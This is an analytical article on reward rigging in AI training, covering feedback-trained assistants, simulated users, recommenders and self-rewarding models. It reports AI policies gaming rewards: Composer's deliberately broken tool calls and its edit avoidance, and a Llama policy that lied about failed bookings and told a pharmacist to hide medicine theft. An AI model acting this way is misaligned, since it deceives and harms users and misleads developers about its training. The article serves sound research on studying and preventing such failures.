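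The developers also found two ways the policy had avoided bad rewards. At first, they discarded any example in which Composer incorrectly called a tool, such as a command to read a file. The policy learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure loses 1 and the policy succeeds at some task 30 per cent of the time. A real attempt earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call has no effect on training. As training makes real attempts less likely, broken calls become a larger share of what the policy does. The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

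Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward depended on its edits and it could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a question. The developers noticed that it was editing much less and changed the reward.

Success measures can hide this kind of avoidance. Suppose users make 80 easy requests and 20 risky ones, and keep 90 per cent of the easy edits and 40 per cent of the risky ones. Overall they keep 80 edits, or 80 per cent. If the policy answers all the risky requests with questions, users keep 90 per cent of its edits, but only 72 in total.

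Jackson and colleagues argue that such hacks are harder to get away with in real use than in simulation because users who want to finish their work will object, which turns each hack into a bug report. This seems plausible for programming, where bad code eventually fails, but users are less likely to object to behaviour they enjoy. An unusual drop in activity alerted Cursor's developers that the model was avoiding edits, but flattery may not cause such a drop.

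Cursor also uses reactions less directly. In the talk *Recursive Model Improvement* (AI Engineer, 2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson describes sorting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and comments into weaknesses that later versions should address. Cursor uses these to guide new tests and training tasks, many with results that a program can check. The policy can still influence which weaknesses users report, but a flattering answer does not directly earn a higher reward.

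### What users come to want

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured whether an assistant changed its users' preferences, which none of these deployments did. Their paper, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, reports a randomised trial in which 2,028 adults in the UK talked to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to vary how "relationship-seeking" it was, meaning how much it showed emotion, talked about itself and expressed interest in the user.

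In the first session, participants rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale of 100, than versions adjusted the other way. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. But after a month, the wish for future AI companionship was 5.8 points higher among those who had used relationship-seeking versions, after adjusting for what they had wanted at the start. In a separate trial, a single conversation made no significant difference to this wish a month later. Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful, and using them brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health.

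The effect on a reward model would depend on which reaction the developer used. If users rated each conversation, relationship-seeking behaviour would earn less reward as the weeks passed, so a refit would partly correct the first impression. A reward based on people's wish to return could favour the behaviour more. In that case the policy would have changed users' preferences, and the next reward model would learn the changed preferences even if every user responded and reported them accurately, so correcting for response rates would not help.

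Kirk and colleagues did not train their models on the participants' reactions, so the trial shows only one part of such a loop. The changes were also modest on average, and the most relationship-seeking version was less appealing than a moderate one.

### Whether these deployments can be rigged

The published details allow only partial answers to the three questions about rigging.

| Deployment | Can the policy change what is learned? | Can it shift it on average? | Does training reward it for doing so? |
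|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's thumbs signal | Yes, if OpenAI trains later signals on the new model's thumbs | Probably, unless it corrects for who reacts | Unknown |
| Meta's predicted hearts | Not in the study, which had no refit | Probably, after a refit that treats silence as negative | No, the reward model stayed fixed |
| Cursor Tab | Only through users' habits, since a fixed rule scores each reaction | Possibly | Not in the published reward |
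| Cursor Composer | Yes, broken calls kept failures out of the data | Yes, until the developers counted those calls | It rewarded avoiding a penalty, with no credit for effects on later rewards |

Composer comes closest to a steering incentive, because training favoured outputs that removed evidence against the policy. But it favoured them because they avoided an immediate penalty. Any effects on what later versions learned or on users' habits were by-products.

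Longer-term rewards could change this. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, and Han and colleagues propose training on signals such as retention and trust. Such rewards could penalise advice that users later regret, which a thumbs-up misses. They would also reward a policy for what happens to its users between conversations. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a reward based on users' desire for more AI companionship would have favoured the relationship-seeking versions, although those versions left people no better off.

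## Simulated users whose reactions the policy can change

Training an assistant on real people's reactions until it manipulates some of them would be expensive and, in sensitive settings, unethical, so researchers have used simulated users whose reactions follow rules the researchers choose. These simulations show what a policy learns when manipulating users raises its reward. They don't show whether manipulation would raise its reward with real people, though persuasion experiments provide some evidence on that question.

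### An assistant that learned to please simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on four kinds of conversation. In the first, users tell a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as gambling or drugs. In the second, they ask for a booking, but the tool returns an error that they can't see. In the third, they ask whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the fourth, they ask political questions that reveal their own views.

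A language model also played the users, rating each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. In every round, the policy held new conversations, and the researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They then trained the policy to make the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely, using KTO, a method that needs only examples labeled good or bad, not pairs.

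The original model behaved well in almost all conversations, except for some about trying something harmful. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to do harm. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, wondered about selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained policy called this a temporary loan and told her to keep a close eye on the inventory so that nobody would notice. It told other users that their failed bookings had gone through, or agreed with their extreme political views. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

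In most of these conversations the policy exploited its raters without changing them. A simulated user who approved of encouragement to gamble in the fifth round would have approved of it in the first. In the conversations about trying something harmful, however, the assistant's advice could change the user's later ratings. A model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead after the advice, and users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to give higher ratings afterwards. The policy learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to act and so raised its later ratings. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but suggest that a policy could learn to identify the users who do respond this way.

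### Two per cent of users

Williams and colleagues first simulated therapy conversations in which every user would reward harmful encouragement. They then added users who preferred good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat the others properly.

The rarity of vulnerable users offers little protection if the policy can recognise them. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable, and that harmful encouragement raises their ratings by 2 points and lowers everyone else's by 2. A policy that cannot tell users apart would lose 1.92 points on average by encouraging everyone, so training would discourage harmful encouragement. But a policy that can recognise the vulnerable users can encourage only them, gaining 2 points with each and losing nothing with the rest.

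The policy recognised vulnerable users from notes about each user, similar to an assistant's memory of past conversations. The notes described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In a follow-up where half the users were vulnerable, the researchers replaced these descriptions with an arbitrary clue: vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The policy learned the harmful behaviour faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made a safety-trained model more careful. When the notes and opening messages contained no clue, the policy relied on the user's replies, and behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with others.

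A policy usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its output, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. When users give the feedback instead, the policy can adapt to the particular person who will rate its output.

### Safeguards that hid the problem or moved it

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the policy's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem, since the trained policy scored the same as the original model when 2 per cent of users were vulnerable.

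They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best. In the booking conversations, the policy stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline examples that remained.

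### What a fitted reward model would change

The experiment used the ratings directly as training labels, so it had no reward model to refit. A developer who fitted one could test its scores for harmful replies before training on those scores. The reward model would also generalise from some users to others, and the result would depend on whether its input included the notes about each user.

Suppose that 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, and that they prefer a harmful reply to an honest one 90 per cent of the time, while other users do so 5 per cent of the time. With enough comparisons, a reward model that receives the notes scores the harmful reply 2.2 points above the honest one for vulnerable users and 2.9 points below it for the rest. A policy trained against this reward model would learn the same targeting as before.

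A reward model without the notes must score a reply the same way for every user. If all users compare the two replies, the harmful one wins 6.7 per cent of the time and scores 2.6 points lower, so the policy gains nothing by using it with anyone. But if the policy already targets vulnerable users, perhaps because it was once trained directly on ratings, only those users compare the two replies, and the refit scores the harmful one 2.2 points higher for everyone. This refit is riggable, because the policy moved the gap D by 4.8 points by determining which users compared the replies. The change might not last, since a policy trained on the new scores would give the harmful reply to all users, and most of them would reject it.

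### Recommenders that change tastes

In the simulations above, users kept the same standards in every round. Research on recommender systems, which choose posts or videos for a person's feed, has looked at policies that change what users like. These systems often train directly on clicks and other signs of engagement.

Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Three probabilities represent the user, each giving the chance of clicking on a post from one type of source. For a strongly left-wing user, these start at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Whenever the recommender shows left-wing or right-wing users a post from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on posts from their own side rises by 5.5 per cent on average, up to a limit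 of 0.75.

The recommender, which earned a point for every click, learned a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested what the user liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, although the user seldom clicked on them, and in the second half it mostly showed posts from the user's own side. Suppose the recommender skips the testing phase and shows the strongly left-wing user 12 right-wing posts, then 18 left-wing ones. The right-wing posts raise the chance of a click on a left-wing post from 0.4 to the limit, and the session earns about 14.7 clicks, compared with 12 for showing only left-wing posts.

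The strategy also appeared with types of user that were not in the recommender's training. It did not appear with centrist users, whose preferences the posts could not change. A crude policy that recommended posts at random for the first third of the session, then kept to whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Training repeatedly led to the polarising strategy even though it had little advantage over the crude policy.

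Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used a more detailed user. They represented preferences and items as directions on a circle, with engagement highest when the two match. The user chooses from a list of items according to

P(user chooses x) ∝ (share of x in the list) × exp(β × engagement with x).

A higher β makes choices less random. After each choice, the user's preferences may shift towards ones the user expects to be easier to satisfy, given what the recommender has been showing. The researchers made β larger in some parts of the circle than in others, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving users to where their choices were more predictable.

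They then scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that chose at random.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
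| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises the sum of all three values over time | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender produced the most engagement, but its items had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The recommender that maximised immediate engagement also shifted preferences, though less, so a policy can change its users even when it optimises only for immediate engagement. The last recommender produced somewhat less engagement but kept users' preferences much closer to their initial ones.

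Real preferences are hidden, so the researchers also trained a network to predict from past choices how users' preferences would change. Its estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but were too favourable to the one that shifted preferences most. Judged by users' initial preferences, that recommender's items had an estimated value of 1.28, when the correct value was −0.08.

### How real people compare

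None of these simulated users was based on measurements of how an assistant changes people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues say they deliberately chose a setting in which a recommender would act on its incentive to change preferences. Williams and colleagues claim only that their simulated users' ratings are plausible for some minorities of users. Real users seldom rate replies, but their simulated users rated every one because the language models were very bad at following instructions to react only occasionally.

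Real people can change their minds after talking to an AI system. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as the canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to how much information the systems provided. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts the AI systems' lead over the human experts at about 5 points on policy views, but finds no evidence of comparable effects outside studies.

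In a field experiment closer to everyday use, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

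Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, since a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument. Their result also counts against simulations in which users drift a long way without noticing. But their chatbot followed an instruction about one policy issue and did not learn from its users' reactions. A policy in training can try many subjects and approaches and keep whatever earns a better reaction. An average shift of 1 point could also include much larger shifts in a few people, and a few were enough in the therapy simulation. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month of regular use had a clearer effect on users' wish for AI companionship, which is closer to an assistant's own reward.

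The direction of the change matters as well as its size. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports conversations in which an AI system tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their views, for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could make people more confident. In the simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh, by contrast, content from the opposing side strengthens a user's leaning. They took that rule from research on social media, and people may react differently to a stream of posts than to a conversation. If chatbot users react as the people in the experiment did, the three-phase strategy would probably fail, because the opposing content would weaken the preference the policy meant to exploit.

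### Which preference the learner is supposed to learn

A mistaken rating can usually be identified. For example, a rater who approved of the robot's false grasp would withdraw the approval after seeing it from another angle. A changed preference is harder to classify because the later rating may correctly report what the user now wants.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues use the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first he values this at −100, but once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he values it at 100. Each version of Bob wants his own preference to apply even if he later becomes the other. If a developer fit one reward model to Bob's ratings from before the change and another to his ratings from after it, the first would score showing him conspiracy theories low and the second would score it high, even though all his ratings were sincere.

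If the target is Bob's earlier preference, the policy has made the second reward model wrong. The developer could prevent this by using only ratings from before the policy affected him. But if the target is his later preference, the second reward model is right and the first is out of date. The refit still counts as riggable under the test on D, because what it learns depends on whether the policy showed Bob the theories. But a better rater model would not help, because the learner has made no error.

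The simulated recommenders present the same choice. The long-term recommender in the table is the best of the three when judged by users' later preferences and the worst when judged by their initial ones. Williams and colleagues faced a similar question when naming their finding, and chose "feedback gaming" over "feedback tampering" because their policies seemed to exploit flaws in users' ratings rather than change users' values. They acknowledge that the mathematics is consistent with either description.

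Some changes look more like corrections. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people's belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 11.6 points after an AI system gave them relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade them. Systems told to persuade without evidence had much less effect. If the target is what a person would believe after hearing the facts, that target existed before the conversation, and the policy only changed how soon the person's ratings matched it. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them, but a thumbs-up does not show which of the two produced it.

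Aiming at users' later preferences can reward a policy for making them easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to help her eat well. The assistant soothes her worries about her health instead, and she ends up truly satisfied. Aiming at initial preferences can keep users from changing. A therapy chatbot trained on a user's first ratings may go on encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question.

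They compare eight possible targets, including these two, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that the best action is often to do nothing. They also point out that one can retell Bob's story with the same numbers so that the influence seems welcome. A developer therefore cannot determine the right target from ratings alone, however many rounds they collect.

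## Policies that label their own outputs

In the set-ups described so far, people or models standing in for them supplied the feedback, and the policy could affect it only through the outputs they saw. Some developers instead have the policy grade its own outputs, because human feedback is expensive and people may not be able to judge work beyond their own abilities. Each update to the policy therefore also changes the rater. Some of these policies improved throughout training, but one eventually answered every mathematics problem with the number 1.

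### A model that grades its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with Meta's Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading responses. After that, each round had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current policy writes four responses to each prompt.
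3. The same policy grades each response from 0 to 5, following written instructions that add points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It grades each response three times, and the developers average the grades.
4. The developers pair the highest-graded response with the lowest, discard ties, and train the policy directly on these comparisons.

| Version of the model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Judge's agreement with human rankings | Response length, relative to the first version |
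|---|---|---|---|
| After training on human examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
| After one self-labelled round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| After two self-labelled rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

GPT-4 decided the win rates and may have favoured longer responses, though a small comparison by the researchers showed the same trend. The agreement figures come from human-written responses, so they don't show whether the policy, as judge, had begun to overrate the kind of response it was learning to write, which is the error that matters for rigging. Yuan and colleagues left open whether their policy could learn to exploit its own grades.

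A follow-up, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), also had the model evaluate its own judgments and trained it to judge better. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the judge needs this training because, if it stops improving, its feedback becomes less useful and the policy learns to exploit it. The judge's agreement with people rose from 57.7 per cent in the first round to 66.6 in the second, then fell to 63.4 and 63.0 in the next two.

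In the theoretical model in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a response's reward is the natural logarithm of the probability that the current policy gives it. If the policy becomes twice as likely to write one response while its probability of writing another stays the same, the reward gap D between them increases by 0.69 points, whatever their quality.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority

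When problems have short, definite answers, a policy can label its outputs by taking a vote among them instead of grading each one. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 64 answers to each problem and treated the most common one as correct. Answers that matched it earned a reward of 1, and all others earned 0. The paper trained models on the test problems themselves, without the true answers. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

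The method can also make a policy worse. Suppose that 40 per cent of its answers to a problem are right, 45 per cent share one wrong answer because of a common slip, and the rest are scattered. With enough samples, the wrong answer almost always wins the vote. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the odds of the winning answer relative to every other answer.

| Rounds of training | Common wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
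|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| 1 | 62% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% | 1% |

With only 64 samples, the right answer is more likely to win by chance. It wins about a third of the votes at first, and an early win could put it ahead. But after one round in which the wrong answer is rewarded, the right answer wins only about one vote in a thousand.

If the policy had started with the two shares swapped, the same rule would have marked the right answer as correct. Averaged over votes of 64 samples, the gap D between the right answer and the wrong one is −0.33 for the original policy and +0.33 for the swapped one. The labelling is riggable, since changing the policy shifts D by about 0.67 on a scale where a correct answer earns 1.

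Zuo and colleagues explain why training can succeed even when the majority answer is often wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37 per cent of problems, but 92 per cent of individual rewards were correct. When the majority answer is wrong, the reward is mistaken only for outputs that match it and for outputs with the right answer. These make up 85 per cent of outputs in the example above. But the most common answer from Zuo and colleagues' model had only 16.6 per cent of the votes, so most outputs were scattered wrong answers that correctly earned nothing. Training can still go wrong on these problems, because the only answer that earns a reward is a wrong one.

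Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, mathematically analyse training on a single problem. They show that when an answer's reward is the chance that another sample agrees with it, training almost always ends with whichever answer led at the start, unless something keeps the policy's answers varied. Encouraging variety in a way that treats all answers alike can keep the right answer from disappearing, but it never changes which answer is ahead. In an experiment on a standard set of mathematics problems, a bonus for rare answers made it more likely that at least one of 32 answers was right, but made single answers less accurate.

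### Gains, damage and collapse

Zuo and colleagues found that a policy could become more accurate than its original majority vote, by more than 20 points in one case. This would be impossible if the policy settled on the initially leading answer to every problem, so training on some problems must help with others.

Part of what transfers may simply be learning to finish within the limit of 3,072 tokens (pieces of words). Before training, their smallest model solved 25.9 per cent of the easiest problems in one set and 22.3 per cent of the hardest, which suggests that many failures had little to do with difficulty. Training cut its average response to the easiest problems from 2,339 tokens to 624 and raised its accuracy on them to 71.2 per cent. Some of that gain probably came from finishing in time.

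Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems across several models. Before training, the models could reliably solve 44.5 per cent of the problems. Training made them worse at another 21.6 per cent that they could initially solve, and taught them to solve only 0.7 per cent that they previously could not. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse at 53.8 per cent of the problems in one set, even though its overall accuracy on that set rose. A stronger model got worse at only 0.8 per cent, because its majority answers were mostly right from the start.

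On the problems that the Llama model ended up getting wrong, the right answer won the vote about 58 per cent of the time at first, but almost never by the last third of training. Analysing each problem separately would not predict this, because the right answer was initially ahead more often than not. Training on other problems can apparently turn a right majority into a wrong one.

Longer training can destroy the policy. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a policy for agreeing with the majority of its 32 answers to each problem, then tested it on problems it had not trained on. With each of three training sets, the policy at its best was about twice as accurate as the original model. With two of them, it did about as well as a policy trained on the true answers. With the third, which had 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after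 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By step 1,200, the policy responded to every prompt with incoherent text and the answer 1.

A policy that always gives the same answer earns the full reward, because that answer always agrees with the majority. The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going well.

Self-labelling stayed stable in several other cases. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the policy's answers soon agreed with each other on nearly all of them, which left it almost nothing to learn. Training on the easiest third of the large set also avoided collapse for at least three passes through the data. Where collapse occurred, a small set of problems with known answers was enough to show when to stop training. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026)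 likewise reports early success followed by collapse, and stable training on small datasets. It also finds that training on incorrect majority votes can still improve reasoning.

Lin and colleagues tried to protect right answers while they still had votes. Their method reduces the reward while the majority answer keeps changing, and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes, which would include the right answer in the 40 per cent example. It also skips many updates on problems where one answer has taken over after competing with others. This lowered the share of problems on which the Llama model got worse from 60.2 to 28.0 per cent. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an outside tool, which can overrule a popular wrong answer because its result does not depend on how many samples agree.

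### Judges that train alongside the policy

Many recent designs train a judge together with the policy but keep part of the feedback fixed. *Cooper* (2025) updates both in every training step and gives the reward model a reference answer to compare each response with.

In *AudioRSI* (2026), a model that reasons about audio compares its own lines of reasoning in pairs. Each line of reasoning earns a reward equal to the share of comparisons it wins, counting ties as half, plus a separate reward for the outcome. If the model judges each pair consistently, the average reward from the comparisons is always one half, so the model cannot raise it by judging more generously. It can still change which style of reasoning wins. The paper weights the two rewards equally, so if the outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a wrong answer whose reasoning wins every comparison earns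 as much as a right answer whose reasoning loses them all.

In other designs, one model writes a rubric, a list of criteria for judging responses to a given prompt, and another applies it. *EvoLM* (2026) alternates between training the policy and training the rubric writer on comparisons built from the policy's outputs. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) starts the policy and the rubric writer from the same model. Both freeze the model that applies the rubric, but the criteria can still change with the policy's outputs. If the policy stopped making some kind of mistake for a while, the rubric writer might become less likely to include a criterion for it, and the policy could then make the mistake again without being penalized.

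In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), a single model writes guidance for itself and then acts on it, and the guidance also provides part of its reward. One objective trains both the guidance and the actions. Training could therefore reinforce overly favourable guidance, as it does any other output that raises the reward.

### What freezing the judge changes

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm comes from letting the judge change. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to respond safely, and used GPT-5 to measure the true quality of its responses. In the first round, they reversed some of the model's own labels and trained on the result. They then continued training in two ways, one with the latest version of the model as judge and one with a frozen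 copy of the original. Both policies kept training on their own new responses, and no more labels were reversed.

| First-round labels that agreed with GPT-5 | Quality before training | After the shared first round | After round 3, changing judge | After round 3, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72.1% | 89.9% | 89.4% | 76.6% | 89.3% |
| 17.0% | 89.9% | 60.4% | 11.6% | 54.4% |

In the first row, the changing judge caused almost all the damage. In the second row, the bad labels did serious harm in a single round, and the frozen judge limited further losses but did not repair the policy.

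Quality can rise or fall with a changing judge even when no labels are reversed. Under these conditions, this model's quality rose to 92.2 per cent and two other models also improved, but a smaller Llama model's quality fell from 88.6 to 45.4 per cent. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the label accuracy needed for training to succeed depends on the model and the task.

Shafayat and colleagues froze the majority vote in a similar way. They had the original model vote once on every problem and used those labels throughout training. Training remained stable, and the policy did about as well as the one that kept updating its labels. Answering 1 to everything no longer earns full reward, because it can't change the labels to 1. But in the 40 per cent example, the frozen label would still be the common wrong answer, and training would still make the policy more likely to give it.

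*Co-rewarding* (2025) also attributes collapse to rewards produced by the current policy, and reports stable training after separating the rewards from that policy. According to Zhu and colleagues, one of its methods uses a slowly updated teacher, which weakens the policy's influence on the labels but does not remove it.

A judge can change even if its written principles stay the same. Yuan and colleagues used the same grading instructions in every round, but the model that applied them changed. They contrast this with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on AI feedback guided by written principles, which uses a fixed, separate reward model. The wording of the instructions also affects the judgments. When Yuan and colleagues tried a different set, also with a five-point scale, a model's agreement with human rankings was 26.6 per cent instead of 65.1. A fixed judge with poorly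 worded instructions would repeat the resulting errors in every round.

If the judge's model, its principles and the information it receives are all fixed, its expected score for a response is the same whichever policy wrote it. A policy trained directly on those scores therefore cannot change D. But if developers fit a reward model to the judge's choices and refit it on each new policy's outputs, the policy can again affect the result. In the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, for example, the AI rater never changed, but the reward model still learned to favour the word "AI" because of how the policy used it.

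Freezing the judge also leaves its mistakes in place, and a policy can overoptimise against it as against any fixed reward model. In *RLVP* (2026), a model acting as its own critic caught every violation of a rule but also reported violations in about 6 per cent of cases that had none. Using the critic's judgements as a training reward had no effect, and a frozen copy failed in the same way, while a simple programmed rule worked in every run.

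*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies until their judges gave them almost the highest possible scores. When the training judges didn't reason before scoring, a stronger AI judge found severe reward hacking. When they did reason, the stronger judge's scores rose too. This is encouraging, but the stronger judge would not detect errors it shares with the training judges. A frozen copy of the original policy has a similar weakness because it probably shares many of the policy's misconceptions.

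### The three questions for each design

| Source of the labels | Can the policy change what is learned? | Can it shift it on average? | Does training reward it for doing so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy grades itself | Yes, every update also changes the judge | Very probably, since no new outside evidence corrects the judge | No, a response earns only its current grade |
| Majority vote of the current policy | Yes, its answers are the votes | Yes | Not for its effect on later votes |
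| Rubrics trained on the policy's outputs | Yes | Probably, unless the rubric writer also has outside evidence | Not when the two train in turn |
| Guidance and actions trained together | Yes, the policy writes part of its own reward | Probably, though rewards from the task limit this | It can reward favourable guidance now, but not its effect on later rewards |
| Majority vote of the original model, taken once | No | No | No |
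| Frozen judge, scores used directly | No | No | No |
| Frozen judge, with a reward model refit on its choices | Yes, through the outputs that the judge compares | Yes, if the reward model is imperfect | Not in the usual loop |

In majority voting, however, the lack of an incentive to steer the reward offers little protection. Hwang and Hwang's equations treat the reward as fixed while calculating each update, so the policy gets no credit for changing it. Suppose the reward for answer i is pᵢ, the probability that another sample agrees. The average reward is then the sum of pᵢ² over all answers. With the rewards held fixed, the benefit of making answer i slightly more likely is pᵢ. If the calculation also included the effect on the rewards, the benefit would be 2pᵢ. Credit for changing the reward would therefore double the size of each update without changing its direction, and the policy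 would still move towards the answer it already favoured.

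## Whether training rewards a policy for steering later reward models

In majority voting, crediting the policy for its effect on the reward would speed up training without changing its direction, but in other set-ups it could reverse that direction. Whether a policy gets this credit depends on which rewards the training method adds up and on how developers choose between policies.

Suppose a policy trains for two rounds, with the reward model refit in between. An honest output gets a reward of 1.0 in each round. A steering output gets only 0.9 in the first round, but raters' reactions to it make the next reward model score this policy higher.

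| Kind of output | First-round reward | Second-round reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Steering | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

If the first round of training counts only the first-round reward, it favours honesty, 1.0 against 0.9. If it maximises the total reward, it favours steering, 2.4 against 2.0. The policy can rig the refit equally well in both cases, but it has an incentive to do so only in the second. Many training methods multiply later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1. This offers little protection here, because steering still earns more with any factor above 0.2.

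As far as the published accounts show, the training rounds at Anthropic and Meta gave the policy no incentive to steer later reward models, because no later reward counted towards an earlier output.

The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, makes the same comparison in terms of how common a trait becomes. Its selection term depends on how the trait varies with reproductive success, and its transmission term covers changes between parent and offspring. If half of a policy's outputs steer, and training copies each kind in proportion to its reward, the share that steers falls to 47 per cent when only the first round counts and rises to 55 per cent when both rounds count. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the equation to a language model training on school mathematics problems. Over 20 training steps, the equation accurately described changes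 in features of the model's internal activity, and a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change.

Training reinforces habits that correlate with high reward, so a habit of steering later reward models could spread even if the policy gets no credit for the later effects and so has no incentive to steer. The habit would only have to occur mostly in outputs that the current reward model already scores highly.

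### Why single outputs rarely get the credit

Even a method that adds up rewards across rounds might not teach a policy to steer, because one output has very little effect on a refit. Suppose each round has 10,000 outputs that contribute equally to the rise of 0.5 in the next round's average reward. A single steering output then raises the next round's total by 0.5, more than the 0.1 it gives up. But if individual rewards vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, that total varies by about 100 by chance. A method that learned the effect of one output at a time would need about 40,000 rounds to reduce the chance error in its estimate to the size of the effect.

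Comparing whole policies is much more sensitive. If one policy always steers and another never does, their average second-round rewards differ by 0.5, with a chance error of about 0.014. A developer might run several copies of the loop, each with its own reward model, and keep the copy with the highest final score. That choice would favour steering even if every training step had counted only the current reward.

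### Selection between short-sighted learners

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this kind of selection in deliberately simple environments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs, as a policy does when its outputs affect the next reward model. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent.

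In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous move. Cooperating costs 0.5 now and adds 1 to the reward at the next step. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. But training counts only the immediate reward, so the agent should learn to defect. Defection is the intended behaviour, and cooperation corresponds to steering.

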